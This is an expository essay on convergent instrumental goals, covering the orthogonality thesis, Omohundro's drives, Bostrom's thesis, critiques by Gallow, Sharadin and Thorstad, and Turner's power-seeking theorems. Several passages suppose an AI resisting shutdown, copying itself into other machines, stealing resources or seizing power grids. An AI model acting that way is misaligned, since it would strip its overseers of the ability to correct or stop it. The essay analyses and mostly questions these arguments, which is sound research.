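# Convergent Instrumental Goals: Whether Most Agents Would Seek Resources, Computing Power and Knowledge of Physics

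## What a convergent instrumental goal is

A convergent instrumental goal is a subgoal that agents with very different final goals would share, because it helps achieve nearly all of those goals. For example, someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to restore a church both have a reason to save money. The idea matters most in the study of advanced artificial intelligence, where people may not know exactly what a system is aiming at. If some subgoals serve almost any aim, people can still predict part of the system's behaviour. The usual candidates are matter and energy, computing power, knowledge and technology, survival, and the preservation of one's present goals. A powerful machine that pursued these could end up competing with people for the same things, which is why people have argued about the idea for nearly twenty years.

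### Means, ends and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve a final goal. In a 2007 essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with someone whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin, but only because he expects it to cure her. If he came to believe it would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her.

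Yudkowsky puts numbers on the case. Let "sister lives" count as 1 and "sister dies" as 0, and suppose she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Giving the drug scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so the agent gives the drug. The utility function, which assigns values to outcomes, doesn't assign a value to penicillin itself. Penicillin is valuable only because of the probabilities, and it loses that value if they change. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a planning shortcut. Getting into the car usually helps with reaching the supermarket, so a planner can aim at that, but nobody would rip the door off with a steam shovel to get in.

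Most arguments about convergence assume an agent that maximizes expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, admits that this is a substantive assumption, but it concerns how an agent chooses means to its ends and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

It is less clear whether real machines would fit the assumption. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would travel in circles, wasting time and energy, so a system able to rewrite itself has a reason to remove the flaw. From such cases, people have predicted that advanced AI would behave as if maximizing expected utility, a prediction Bales sets out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. Tarsney doubts the argument, though he keeps the assumption for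 his own analysis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's reason for doubt is that an agent loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit them, and fixing them takes effort.

### Any goal, any intelligence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. On this view, a machine's intelligence would not guarantee that it recognized a silly goal as silly. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complex motivations, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

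Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, supports the claim with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still eat in the meantime. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning without the payment. The weak form of the thesis is only that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent needs no contortion or blind spot to keep it on task, and that having this goal adds no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips.

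Neither form is a claim about likelihood. Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible but hard to build in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible from the stronger claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any goals. The paperclip bounty supports only the first claim.

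Others object to more than the shift between the two versions. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), classical decision theory puts knowledge and values in separate variables from the start, so their independence is an assumption, not a finding. This is a fair criticism of the formalism, but the bounty argument does not depend on it. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts the practical version must give up on education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. Convergence arguments are compatible with some of these objections. They require that capable agents can have many different final goals, but not that every goal is equally probable.

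Even if goals can vary that much, convergence is supposed to make some of an agent's behavior predictable. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Instrumental convergence* describes four imaginary superintelligences. One wants as many paperclips as possible, another wants diamonds, a third wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible, and the last wants a flourishing intergalactic civilization of happy beings. These outcomes have little in common (a diamond might contain no iron), but all four agents have to move matter and energy, and the most efficient way to carry energy to a diamond factory is probably also the most efficient way to carry it to a paperclip factory. Even the button agent could use energy to fortify the button, and it could store some for repairs.

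Yudkowsky compares this with finding a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. A visitor would conclude that someone built it for a purpose, even without knowing what the purpose was, because so many projects require pipes and cables.

### From "drives" to a thesis

An early version of the worry came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, recount, Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. (The hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory, stayed open until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026.)

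Omohundro turned the anecdote into a general argument. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) named four "natural drives", beginning with efficiency and self-preservation. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, contains the better-known list. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

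Omohundro's example is a chess robot. Even a robot that cares only about chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot play while it is off. In his talk, Omohundro also predicted that, without very careful design, the robot would break into other machines to copy itself and would steal resources. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands the logic, and that adults in his audiences have stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

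Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of chess positions it searches. This is a strong objection to the example as people usually picture it, because an ordinary chess program does not represent its own power switch and so cannot plan to guard it. Omohundro, however, is describing a system that chooses actions in the world by their likely effect on its goal. Yudkowsky states explicitly that a program will not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and does better with more hardware, or unless training has rewarded it for acting as though it understood this. In 2016 he thought existing algorithms fell short of this requirement. Ten years later, researchers were testing language models for such reasoning. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence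 in RLVR* (2026) uses six tasks based on the classic categories and treats convergence as conditional.

Bostrom gave the idea its present name and form in a 2012 paper. His instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He grouped the candidate goals into five categories, which roughly match Omohundro's drives.

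| Omohundro's drives | Bostrom's categories |
|---|---|
| Modelling and improving oneself | Cognitive enhancement |
| Making goals explicit and acting as a rational economic agent | No separate category |
| Protecting the utility function, and the system that measures utility | Goal-content integrity |
| Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Resource acquisition; technological perfection |

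Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Filling out a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, even though nobody has a drive to do it.

The "therefore" in his thesis connects the claim that something would help with most final goals (the usefulness claim) to the stronger claim that most agents would choose to pursue it (the pursuit claim). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support the usual fears about AI.

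Bostrom expects a superintelligence to pursue the convergent goals, but it might do so by methods that no human would predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this with playing chess against a much stronger program, where the player cannot foresee the program's next move but can be very confident that the program will win.

### How many goals count as most

"A wide range" is vague, but Yudkowsky's Arbital entry gives a rough, more explicit standard. It divides all the policies an agent could follow into X, such as "acquire more resources", and not-X. It then considers all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable utility functions. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, so these goals would fit in a line or two of code. X is convergent if, for at least 90% of these utility functions, the best policy an agent could find falls within X.

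The 90% figure is arbitrary, as Yudkowsky says, and applying the definition means making an informed guess about the programs rather than counting them. But anyone who uses it to claim that X is convergent has to state what X is, what the alternative to X is, and which goals are under consideration.

Tarsney's definition is weaker than Yudkowsky's. Under it, a goal is convergent if an agent with randomly drawn final goals is more likely than not to pursue it. The random draw represents ignorance about the agent's final goals, so it favours no outcome over any other, and swapping the values of two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals. Neither definition describes how an actual AI system gets its goals, which depends on what its developers train it to do.

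### What the claim leaves out

A convergence claim describes what agents would do by default, so it allows exceptions. An agent that wants to make paperclips without using any superconductors will not build superconducting cables, however useful they are to other agents. A person who treasures a particular oak will not fell it for timber, even though the timber would serve most other goals. Yudkowsky also accepts a more important exception, which is that an agent would probably take only the resources it needed if limited effort could finish its task and its utility function penalized side effects. He regards such agents as special cases that engineers would have to build on purpose.

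An agent can pursue a convergent instrumental goal without valuing it for its own sake. Airline passengers all buy tickets, but they do so because they want to get somewhere. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer can seek resources just to make paperclips. If it also valued resources for their own sake, it might hoard wire that it could have bent into paperclips. An agent will therefore drop a convergent goal whenever pursuing it no longer serves its final goals. A good chess program usually protects its pawns, but it will give one up if the sacrifice leads to checkmate. Humans are a partial exception, because evolution gave them curiosity, which makes them like knowledge even when it has no use.

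Yudkowsky presents the claim as a fact about the space of possible agent designs. It has no ethical content. If paperclip makers and diamond makers would both seize every star in reach, nothing follows about whether anyone should do so or whether using those stars would be wrong. The claim also does not predict what people will build. Developers might try to build agents that do not seek resources, and might succeed, so the claim alone does not give the probability that any laboratory will build one that does.

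### The plane-ticket test

The most common mistake in arguing that a goal is convergent is to compare pursuing it only with doing nothing, rather than with the agent's other options. Suppose a traveller wants to get to San Francisco, and Yudkowsky offers to sell her a plane ticket for $20,000. Buying it would serve her goal better than staying at home, but someone else is selling a ticket for $400, and she has other uses for the $19,600 she would save.

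So it is not enough to show that X would help with most goals. For most goals, the best policy within X has to beat the best policy outside it:

max EU(policies in X) > max EU(policies in not-X)

How hard it is to show that a goal is convergently instrumental depends on how broadly the goal is defined. "Acquire resources" is fairly easy to defend, because few goals are likely to be best achieved without acquiring anything. "Acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" probably fails, since there are better ways to mine. But the broad version is less useful for predicting what an agent will do, because an agent that acquires one more joule of energy and then stops has, strictly speaking, acquired resources.

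A narrow strategy can still set a lower bound on how much an agent should achieve. If spreading across space and converting all reachable matter would yield 10^55 paperclips, an efficient and unopposed paperclip maximizer should get at least that many, whatever strategy it uses. Anyone who expects it to behave differently needs to explain how the other behaviour would yield more. Similarly, a critic can refute a proposed convergent goal by describing a strategy that does better, without showing that this strategy is the best possible.

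Assessing each candidate therefore means answering four questions. Which final goals does it serve, and might agents really have those goals? How much time, effort and risk does it require, including the risk that others will resist? What else could the agent do with the same effort, such as relying on someone who already has the thing? And how much of it would the agent want? The last answer depends on whether the final goal is bounded, meaning that a limited amount of effort and resources can satisfy it, or unbounded, meaning that more resources would always serve it better. For example, an agent with an order for a thousand paperclips needs wire, but far less than all the iron in the solar system could supply.

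## Being useful is not the same as being worth pursuing

Bostrom infers that most agents would pursue resources, computing power and knowledge of physics from the claim that these things would be useful to them. The philosopher Gallow considers the two claims separately in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad also separates them. Any forecast of what AI systems will do needs the claim about pursuit, because the claim about usefulness only covers what would help them.

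Gallow uses himself as a counterexample to the inference. A billion dollars might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire. He doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway.

The comparison he is making can be put in symbols. Suppose that trying to get something costs C, succeeds with probability p and brings a benefit G on success, while the best other use of the same effort is worth V. Trying is then the better choice only if

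p × G − C > V

Saying that something is useful for most goals means only that G, the gain from having it, is positive for most goals. Suppose G is 100, the chance p of getting it is 0.1, and trying uses up C = 5 whether or not it succeeds. Trying is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 on average, so an agent that could do something else worth 8 should do that instead.

Gallow's other example is an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Advanced technology might be useful to this agent, but developing it would delay the milk. The same goes for hoarding resources or improving its own thinking. This depends largely on the urgency of the goal, since an agent that had to deliver milk every morning for a century would have time to make up for the initial delay.

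Saying that an AI would have an "incentive" to get resources can mean that resources would help it or that seeking them would be its best choice. People often slide from the first claim to the second. Gallow objects that they defend the first, weaker claim and then draw conclusions that need the second. The first can even be true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively with no downside, then power is useful to everyone. But Gallow points out that birthday candles with no downside are useful in this sense too, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will carry them around. Real resources have downsides, and an agent with several goals may also refuse to seek them on principle, as Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank.

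### Whether intelligence lowers the costs

Perhaps Gallow would try for the billion if he were much cleverer. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would find money, technology and better hardware so easy to acquire that it would pursue them even where a person would not.

Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would face only minor drawbacks is assuming something about what it wants. The orthogonality thesis does not justify that assumption. For all anyone knows, the agent might hate to spend even a minute away from what it is doing.

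This is right about how much an agent minds giving something up, but how much it has to give up also depends on its ability. A machine that can do in an hour what takes a person ten years gives up only an hour, whatever it would have done with the time. So for most goals, greater intelligence should lower C and raise p. But it should also raise V, because a very capable agent is better at reaching its goal directly with what it already has, and may need the money less. Gallow can therefore conclude that intelligence alone does not settle the comparison, but not that it has no effect on C.

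### Drawing an agent's goals at random

Gallow also tests the pursuit claim without relying on these examples. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose final goals are unknown. His model has a finite number of "worlds", each a way that everything might turn out. A function D represents Sia's goals by giving each world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her goals better. Sia calculates the expected utility of an act A by multiplying each D(W) by P_A(W), the probability of world W if she does A, and adding up the results.

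Someone trying to predict Sia does not know D, and so treats the value of each world as a random number. Gallow puts three main conditions on the draw:

- The predictor expects every world to satisfy Sia to the same degree, μ.
- Values are symmetric around μ, so a world is as likely to be worth at least μ + x as it is to be worth at most μ − x.
- Values are independent, so learning how much Sia values some worlds gives no information about how much it values the others.

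He also assumes that the values vary smoothly, so exact ties have probability zero. He chose these conditions to express the kind of ignorance that the orthogonality thesis seems to call for. Testing only a few goals that we happen to think of would risk projecting human wishes onto an alien mind.

If two acts, A and B, have different expected consequences, some goals favour A and others favour B. A makes some set of worlds more likely than B does. A therefore has the higher expected utility under any goal that gives every world in that set a value of x and every other world a lower value of y. Infinitely many choices of x and y will do, and the same argument works for B. This doesn't contradict Bostrom, who never said that all goals favour the same acts.

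More importantly, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, whatever the two acts are. If we reflect any set of goals around μ, so that a world worth μ + 3 becomes worth μ − 3, the reflected goals are just as probable as the originals, because the values are symmetric and independent. But the reflection reverses every preference between acts, so for every possible Sia that would rather seize a power station than water a garden, there is an equally probable Sia that would rather water the garden.

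No single act can therefore have more than an even chance of being Sia's favourite, because she must prefer it to every alternative, and she prefers it to any particular alternative only half the time. If convergence meant that most randomly drawn goals favoured one specific act, these assumptions would rule it out, whatever the act was. Gallow applies a weaker test, asking whether any of the n available acts has a better than 1/n chance of being her favourite.

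### Acts that leave less to chance

Some acts do pass that test. With three or more options, an act can have an even chance of beating each of the others and still be the best option more often than any of them.

If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility is the value of that world, which might be very high or very low. The expected utility of an act that might lead to any of a hundred worlds is an average over them, and the good and bad ones mostly cancel out, so it stays close to μ. The certain act will therefore be the best option more often. It will also be the worst option more often, but that doesn't affect what Sia chooses.

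Gallow proves this for the case where every world's value comes from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The square root equals 1 if the act is certain to lead to one world, about 0.71 if it leads to one of two equally likely worlds, and 0.1 if it leads to one of a hundred equally likely worlds. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the act whose expected utility varies most has about a 38% chance of being chosen, and the others have 33% and 29%. If all three were equally uncertain, each would have a one in three chance, so the effect is modest.

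It also doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks it may count slightly against cognitive enhancement, since Sia cannot know in advance what it would choose once it was cleverer, and against new technology, whose results are hard to predict. He argues that it doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people either. A world without them might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to remove them could depend heavily on how they responded, which might be very hard to foresee. He adds that a choice can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

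There is also a limit on how unlikely an act can be. If Sia can choose between n acts, and cares about which of them it performs, each act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. Act A has an even chance of beating any one rival. Beating one is a sign that its expected utility is high, which can only improve its chances against the rest. So its chance of beating all n − 1 rivals is at least the chance of tossing n − 1 heads in a row. With three acts the minimum is 25%, and since no act can have more than an even chance, each has between a 25% and a 50% chance. With four acts the minimum drops to 12.5%, and with eleven it is below 0.1%, so the minimum offers little guidance when an agent has many options.

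### Agents that care about their own acts

The condition that Sia cares about which act it performs is important. Gallow calls a decision "small world" if two different acts could lead to the same world, which can happen because the description of the world leaves out what the agent did. In a "grand world" decision, each world includes the agent's choice, so no two acts can lead to the same one.

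He illustrates the difference with an agent that can either bring about any world it likes for certain or take a gamble that might lead to any of them. In a small-world decision, no goals make the gamble the uniquely best choice, because its expected utility is an average of the worlds' values and an average cannot be higher than the highest value. The gamble matches the best certain act only if the agent likes all the worlds equally. But in a grand-world version, an agent that enjoys not knowing what will happen could rationally prefer the gamble to everything else. For every act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many goals make it uniquely best. The agent need only value the worlds in which it performs that act more than all the others.

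This weakens a common kind of argument for convergence, that having more resources can never be worse because an agent with more can bring about every outcome it could have brought about with fewer, and some others besides. The argument assumes that an outcome reached with the extra resources is the same as one reached without them. If Sia can care about how the outcome was reached, these are two different worlds, and it may prefer the one without the extra resources. In Gallow's example, a Sia that wants above all to calculate the digits of pi is deciding whether to carry on or take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms, and it might simply not want to take the break. He points out that many formal studies of convergence, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, leave this possibility out because they start from small worlds.

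Real agents can care about what they do, and Gallow is right that a model should allow for this, but his may give such concerns too much weight. A paperclip maximizer, as usually imagined, is indifferent between any two worlds that contain the same number of paperclips. In Gallow's model the chance that two given worlds have exactly the same value is zero, so a random draw never produces a paperclip maximizer. It produces agents that care as much about how they reach an outcome as about the outcome itself, and most of the goals people have in mind when they talk about convergence don't give the means that much weight.

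### What a one-off choice leaves out

A more basic objection is that the model covers only a one-off decision. Money and tools are useful because of what an agent can do with them later, but no act in the model puts Sia in a better position for a later choice. It's no surprise, then, that Sia shows no general preference for such acts.

Gallow extends his results to sequences of choices. If Sia settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, choosing the plan is a one-off decision, and any two plans are again equally likely to be preferred. But this doesn't settle how many good plans start the same way. Suppose there are four plans, all equally uncertain, and three of them start with gathering tools. Each plan has a 25% chance of being the best one, so the chance that Sia starts by gathering tools is 75%. The convergence claim is about this kind of shared step. Arbital defines X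 as a class of policies, and the best policy only has to fall somewhere inside it. Gallow accepts this counting argument and uses it to derive a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, though he denies that this amounts to a bias towards resources or survival.

Some tools increase the effect of each action without giving an agent more plans to choose from. For example, an agent that cares only about the temperature of a room might be able to choose 19, 20 or 21 degrees with a weak heater, and 10, 20 or 30 with a strong heating and cooling system. Both give it three options. If the value it places on each temperature is independent of the others, it has no reason to expect a better result from the strong system. But if it values similar temperatures similarly, 19, 20 and 21 are worth almost the same to it, while 10, 20 and 30 might differ in any way. The strong system is then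 hardly ever worse, and it is better in two cases out of three, when the agent likes 10 or 30 best. Whether greater control over the world is worth having can therefore depend on the probability distribution from which the model draws the agent's goals.

### Which goals to count

Independence is the hardest of Gallow's conditions to defend. In his model, knowing that an agent loves one world doesn't help predict whether it loves or loathes another that differs only in the position of one grain of sand. Hardly any goals people have discussed work like this. An agent that wants many paperclips, or a happy civilization, will value the two worlds almost equally.

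Arbital's standard counts utility functions written as programs of between 20 and 1,000 bits, which gives a very different population of goals. Suppose a goal only sorts worlds into good and bad. There are 2^2000 ways to sort 2,000 worlds, but fewer than 2^1001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, so fewer than one goal in 2^999 has a program that short. Nearly every goal is just a long list of worlds with no pattern, whereas a short program has to use a rule, such as counting paperclips.

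A short rule can still give very different values to similar worlds, just as cryptographic hash functions give very different outputs for similar inputs. Arbital excludes such cases by requiring that the goal, together with the way acts lead to outcomes, be regular enough for an agent to search for good policies with a realistic amount of computing power. An agent that could learn nothing about one outcome from a similar one would find it very hard to plan. This is a good reason to prefer Arbital's set of goals when predicting what capable planners will do. But the set is also arbitrary, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

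Tarsney's random draw is also impartial between outcomes, and it rules out no assignment of values in advance. But he does not require values to be independent or symmetric around an average, and without those conditions Gallow's even odds can fail. Suppose Sia wants exactly one of three worlds, each equally likely to be the one it wants. Act A leads to the first world for certain, and act B gives an even chance of the second or the third. Sia will prefer A only if it wants the first world, so it prefers B two times out of three. If instead there were exactly one world that Sia wanted to avoid, it would prefer A two times out of three. Neither draw favours any particular world, and with a little noise added both would be acceptable to Tarsney. So Gallow's result requires both impartiality between worlds and that goals that are hard to satisfy be no more common than goals that are hard to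 frustrate.

Thorstad doubts that any way of counting possible values reveals much about a given agent. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. There are two ways to assign these numbers to the two outcomes, and one of them favours robbery. If he could also blackmail her or murder her, at −150 and −500, there would be 24 ways to assign the four numbers, and a crime would come out best in 18 of them. The share of assignments that favour crime rises from a half to three quarters, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random.

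The example is aimed at theorems that count permutations of an agent's values, but it also applies to Gallow's draw and to Arbital's programs. Counting is a reasonable way to express complete ignorance about an agent's goals, but it is a poor guide when we know something about where those goals came from. Gallow acknowledges that training an AI for a particular task might well make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets the point aside for the sake of argument. Tarsney observes that Gallow's case is mainly negative, since it finds a lack of support for convergence on power and does not claim to disprove it.

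### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges the inference without relying on random draws. Sharadin notes that philosophers have long argued from the needs that all agents share, usually to reach optimistic conclusions. John Rawls, for example, thought any reasonable person would want certain "primary goods", whatever their idea of a good life. Bostrom uses the same form of argument to reach a frightening conclusion. He argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and that trying to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources would promote almost any goal, so almost any superintelligence has a reason to try. Sharadin accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but argues that whether the premise about resources is true depends on what "promote" means, which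 philosophers dispute.

The natural view is that an act promotes a goal by making it more likely that the agent will achieve it. The difficulty is to say what the act should be compared with. One proposal is to compare it with doing nothing, but then doing nothing could never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who is certain to get the post unless she pesters the committee. Another is to compare the agent's chances after the act with her chances before it. Sharadin tests this on an academic who wants tenure:

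| Publishing habit | Chance of adopting it | Chance of tenure if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 88% | 95% |
| Sporadic | 10% | 75% |
| None | 2% | 0.1% |

Before the academic decides how much to publish, the chance of tenure is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower that chance to 75%, so on this view it hinders tenure, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

Sharadin's preferred solution is that an act promotes a goal only relative to some other act. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. How alarming a reason is therefore depends on the alternative. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. So he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but his neighbours have nothing to fear from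 it unless those are his only options.

The same applies to resources. Almost any agent would do better to seek extreme amounts than none, but few agents will face only those two options. The worrying claim is that almost any agent would do better to seek extreme amounts than moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks this is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. A maximizer that went to get the million in case the shop was shut would take too long to buy the gum right now.

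Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. If an agent wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, each grain it counts brings the world closer to what it wants, but owning more trucks does not. On this account, too, acquiring resources does not promote most goals. This result should not trouble Bostrom much, because on this account ordinary means do not promote goals either. Boarding a train, for example, does not in itself make the world more like one in which a traveller has visited her grandmother. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of the account usually combine it with one based on probability, and this combination again raises the question of what to compare the act with.

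Much of this argument does not depend on a theory of promotion. An agent that maximizes expected utility already compares each act with all the others, so the contrastive view is close to a philosophical version of the plane-ticket test. Sharadin's main contribution is to show that the strong conclusion requires a comparison between extreme and moderate amounts, and that we cannot make this comparison without assuming something about the agent's goals.

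Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources are always of some use. Sharadin replies by asking for evidence that such goals are common among superintelligent agents, and by returning to Gallow's billionaire. Even if extreme amounts of resources would be better for calculating pi than moderate amounts, they are harder to get, and a failed attempt can leave the agent worse off than if it had aimed lower. An agent that seized a national power grid to run its calculations might lose the computers it started with. That risk is much smaller for an agent that rents a few more servers, so whether more resources are worth pursuing for an open-ended goal depends on which resource the agent is after and how it would have to get it.

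## What can be proved about keeping options open and gaining power

Several theorems cover the later choices that Gallow's one-off model leaves out. They show that, under most goals, an agent does better to keep more outcomes within reach. People disagree about how much this implies about real machines.

### Shuffling the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by collecting rewards. The model has a finite number of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning each state a number, which the agent receives for each step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate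 γ, which is between 0 and 1. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a dead end, where the agent would stay for good. The right path leads to a junction with three dead ends beyond it. If the agent is patient enough, rewards along the way won't affect its choice, and it will head for the dead end with the highest reward. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four dead ends in 24 ways. In six of them the left dead end gets the 4, so the agent goes left, and in the other 18 it goes right. So if the rewards are drawn at random in a way that treats the four dead ends alike and never produces ties, the agent has a three in four chance of going right. It is more likely to go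 right only because that path leads to three of the four dead ends, each of which is equally likely to have the highest reward.

The general proof pairs each goal that sends the agent left with one that sends it right. Swapping the reward of the left dead end with the reward of a dead end on the right turns a left-favouring goal into a right-favouring one. Different left-favouring goals have different partners, so they can never outnumber the right-favouring ones. Here there are three possible swaps, so right-favouring goals outnumber left-favouring ones by three to one.

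In this theorem, Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by counting. They take a reward function, list every distinct way of shuffling its rewards among the states, and count how many shuffles strictly favour each action. Going right is better for most reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shuffles strictly favour right as strictly favour left. So "most" can mean as little as half, and reward functions that leave the agent indifferent don't count. For example, if three of the dead ends are worth 1 and the fourth is worth 0, there are four distinct shuffles. The agent prefers right in the one that puts the 0 on the left, and is indifferent in the other three.

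The theorem also needs the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling some states would turn everything the agent can do on the left into part of what it can do on the right. For the result to hold at every discount rate, the copy has to match in timing too, and few environments are that regular. For an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, only the places where it can end up have to match, so the theorem covers many more cases. An agent that cares only about its next reward, however, is equally likely to go either way at the fork, because each branch begins with a single state.

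The main application is to shutdown, which designers often model as a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that stays on can usually reach many other states where it could settle. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but discarding the score. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state permanently. A living player can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of those functions are unrelated to the usual score.

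The same reasoning applies to any other single state where an agent could stay forever. A robot that maximizes its average reward will also tend not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, though it may well pass through it. Shutdown is different because an agent that enters it cannot leave.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it at a state s as follows:

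Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The average runs over a chosen probability distribution of goals, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbour and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

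This definition of power does not guarantee that optimal agents will seek it. In one environment that Turner and colleagues construct, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is better under two thirds of randomly drawn goals. Power is an average over goals, so a state can have more of it by being much better under a few goals, even if it is slightly worse under many.

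### Agreement from a critic

Gallow illustrates the bias he identifies towards keeping options open with an example called Take or Wait. Sia sees one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are 30 prizes, one plan takes the first prize and the other 29 begin by waiting. If Sia settles on a complete plan and sticks to it, and every plan is equally uncertain, it has a 29 in 30 chance of waiting on the first day.

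The result still holds if Sia decides afresh each day instead of sticking to a plan, as long as it predicts its own later choices. It then compares the first prize with the best of the others. The first prize has an even chance of being better than any particular one of them, but only a 1 in 30 chance of being better than them all.

To show that this is not a bias towards survival, Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with Sia alive, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If Sia survives the round, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so an agent that is equally likely to adopt any plan will probably choose roulette. The example is a good warning against equating more choices with a longer life, but it works only if Sia cares how many rounds it plays. An agent that cares only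 about whether it ends up alive or dead will play only if it prefers death, and if its preferences are drawn at random, the chance of that is one half.

### Whether the count applies to real agents

The shuffling theorem assumes that agents are optimal, but real systems rarely are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole situation. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. On his website, turntrout, Turner applies the idea to "satisficers", which accept any plan that is good enough, and to some policies produced by reinforcement learning.

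The fork shows why optimality matters so little. Suppose an agent picks at random between the two dead ends with rewards of at least 3. Over the 24 shuffles, it picks each dead end a quarter of the time on average, so it still goes right three quarters of the time. An agent that picked the lowest reward would go right just as often. Much less competent agents can therefore show the same tendency. It comes from how the theorem counts goals and involves no reasoning about power. Whether it carries over to a real system depends on whether the count reflects how that system got its goals. In a later post on turntrout, Turner calls the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment and prefers the 2022 paper.

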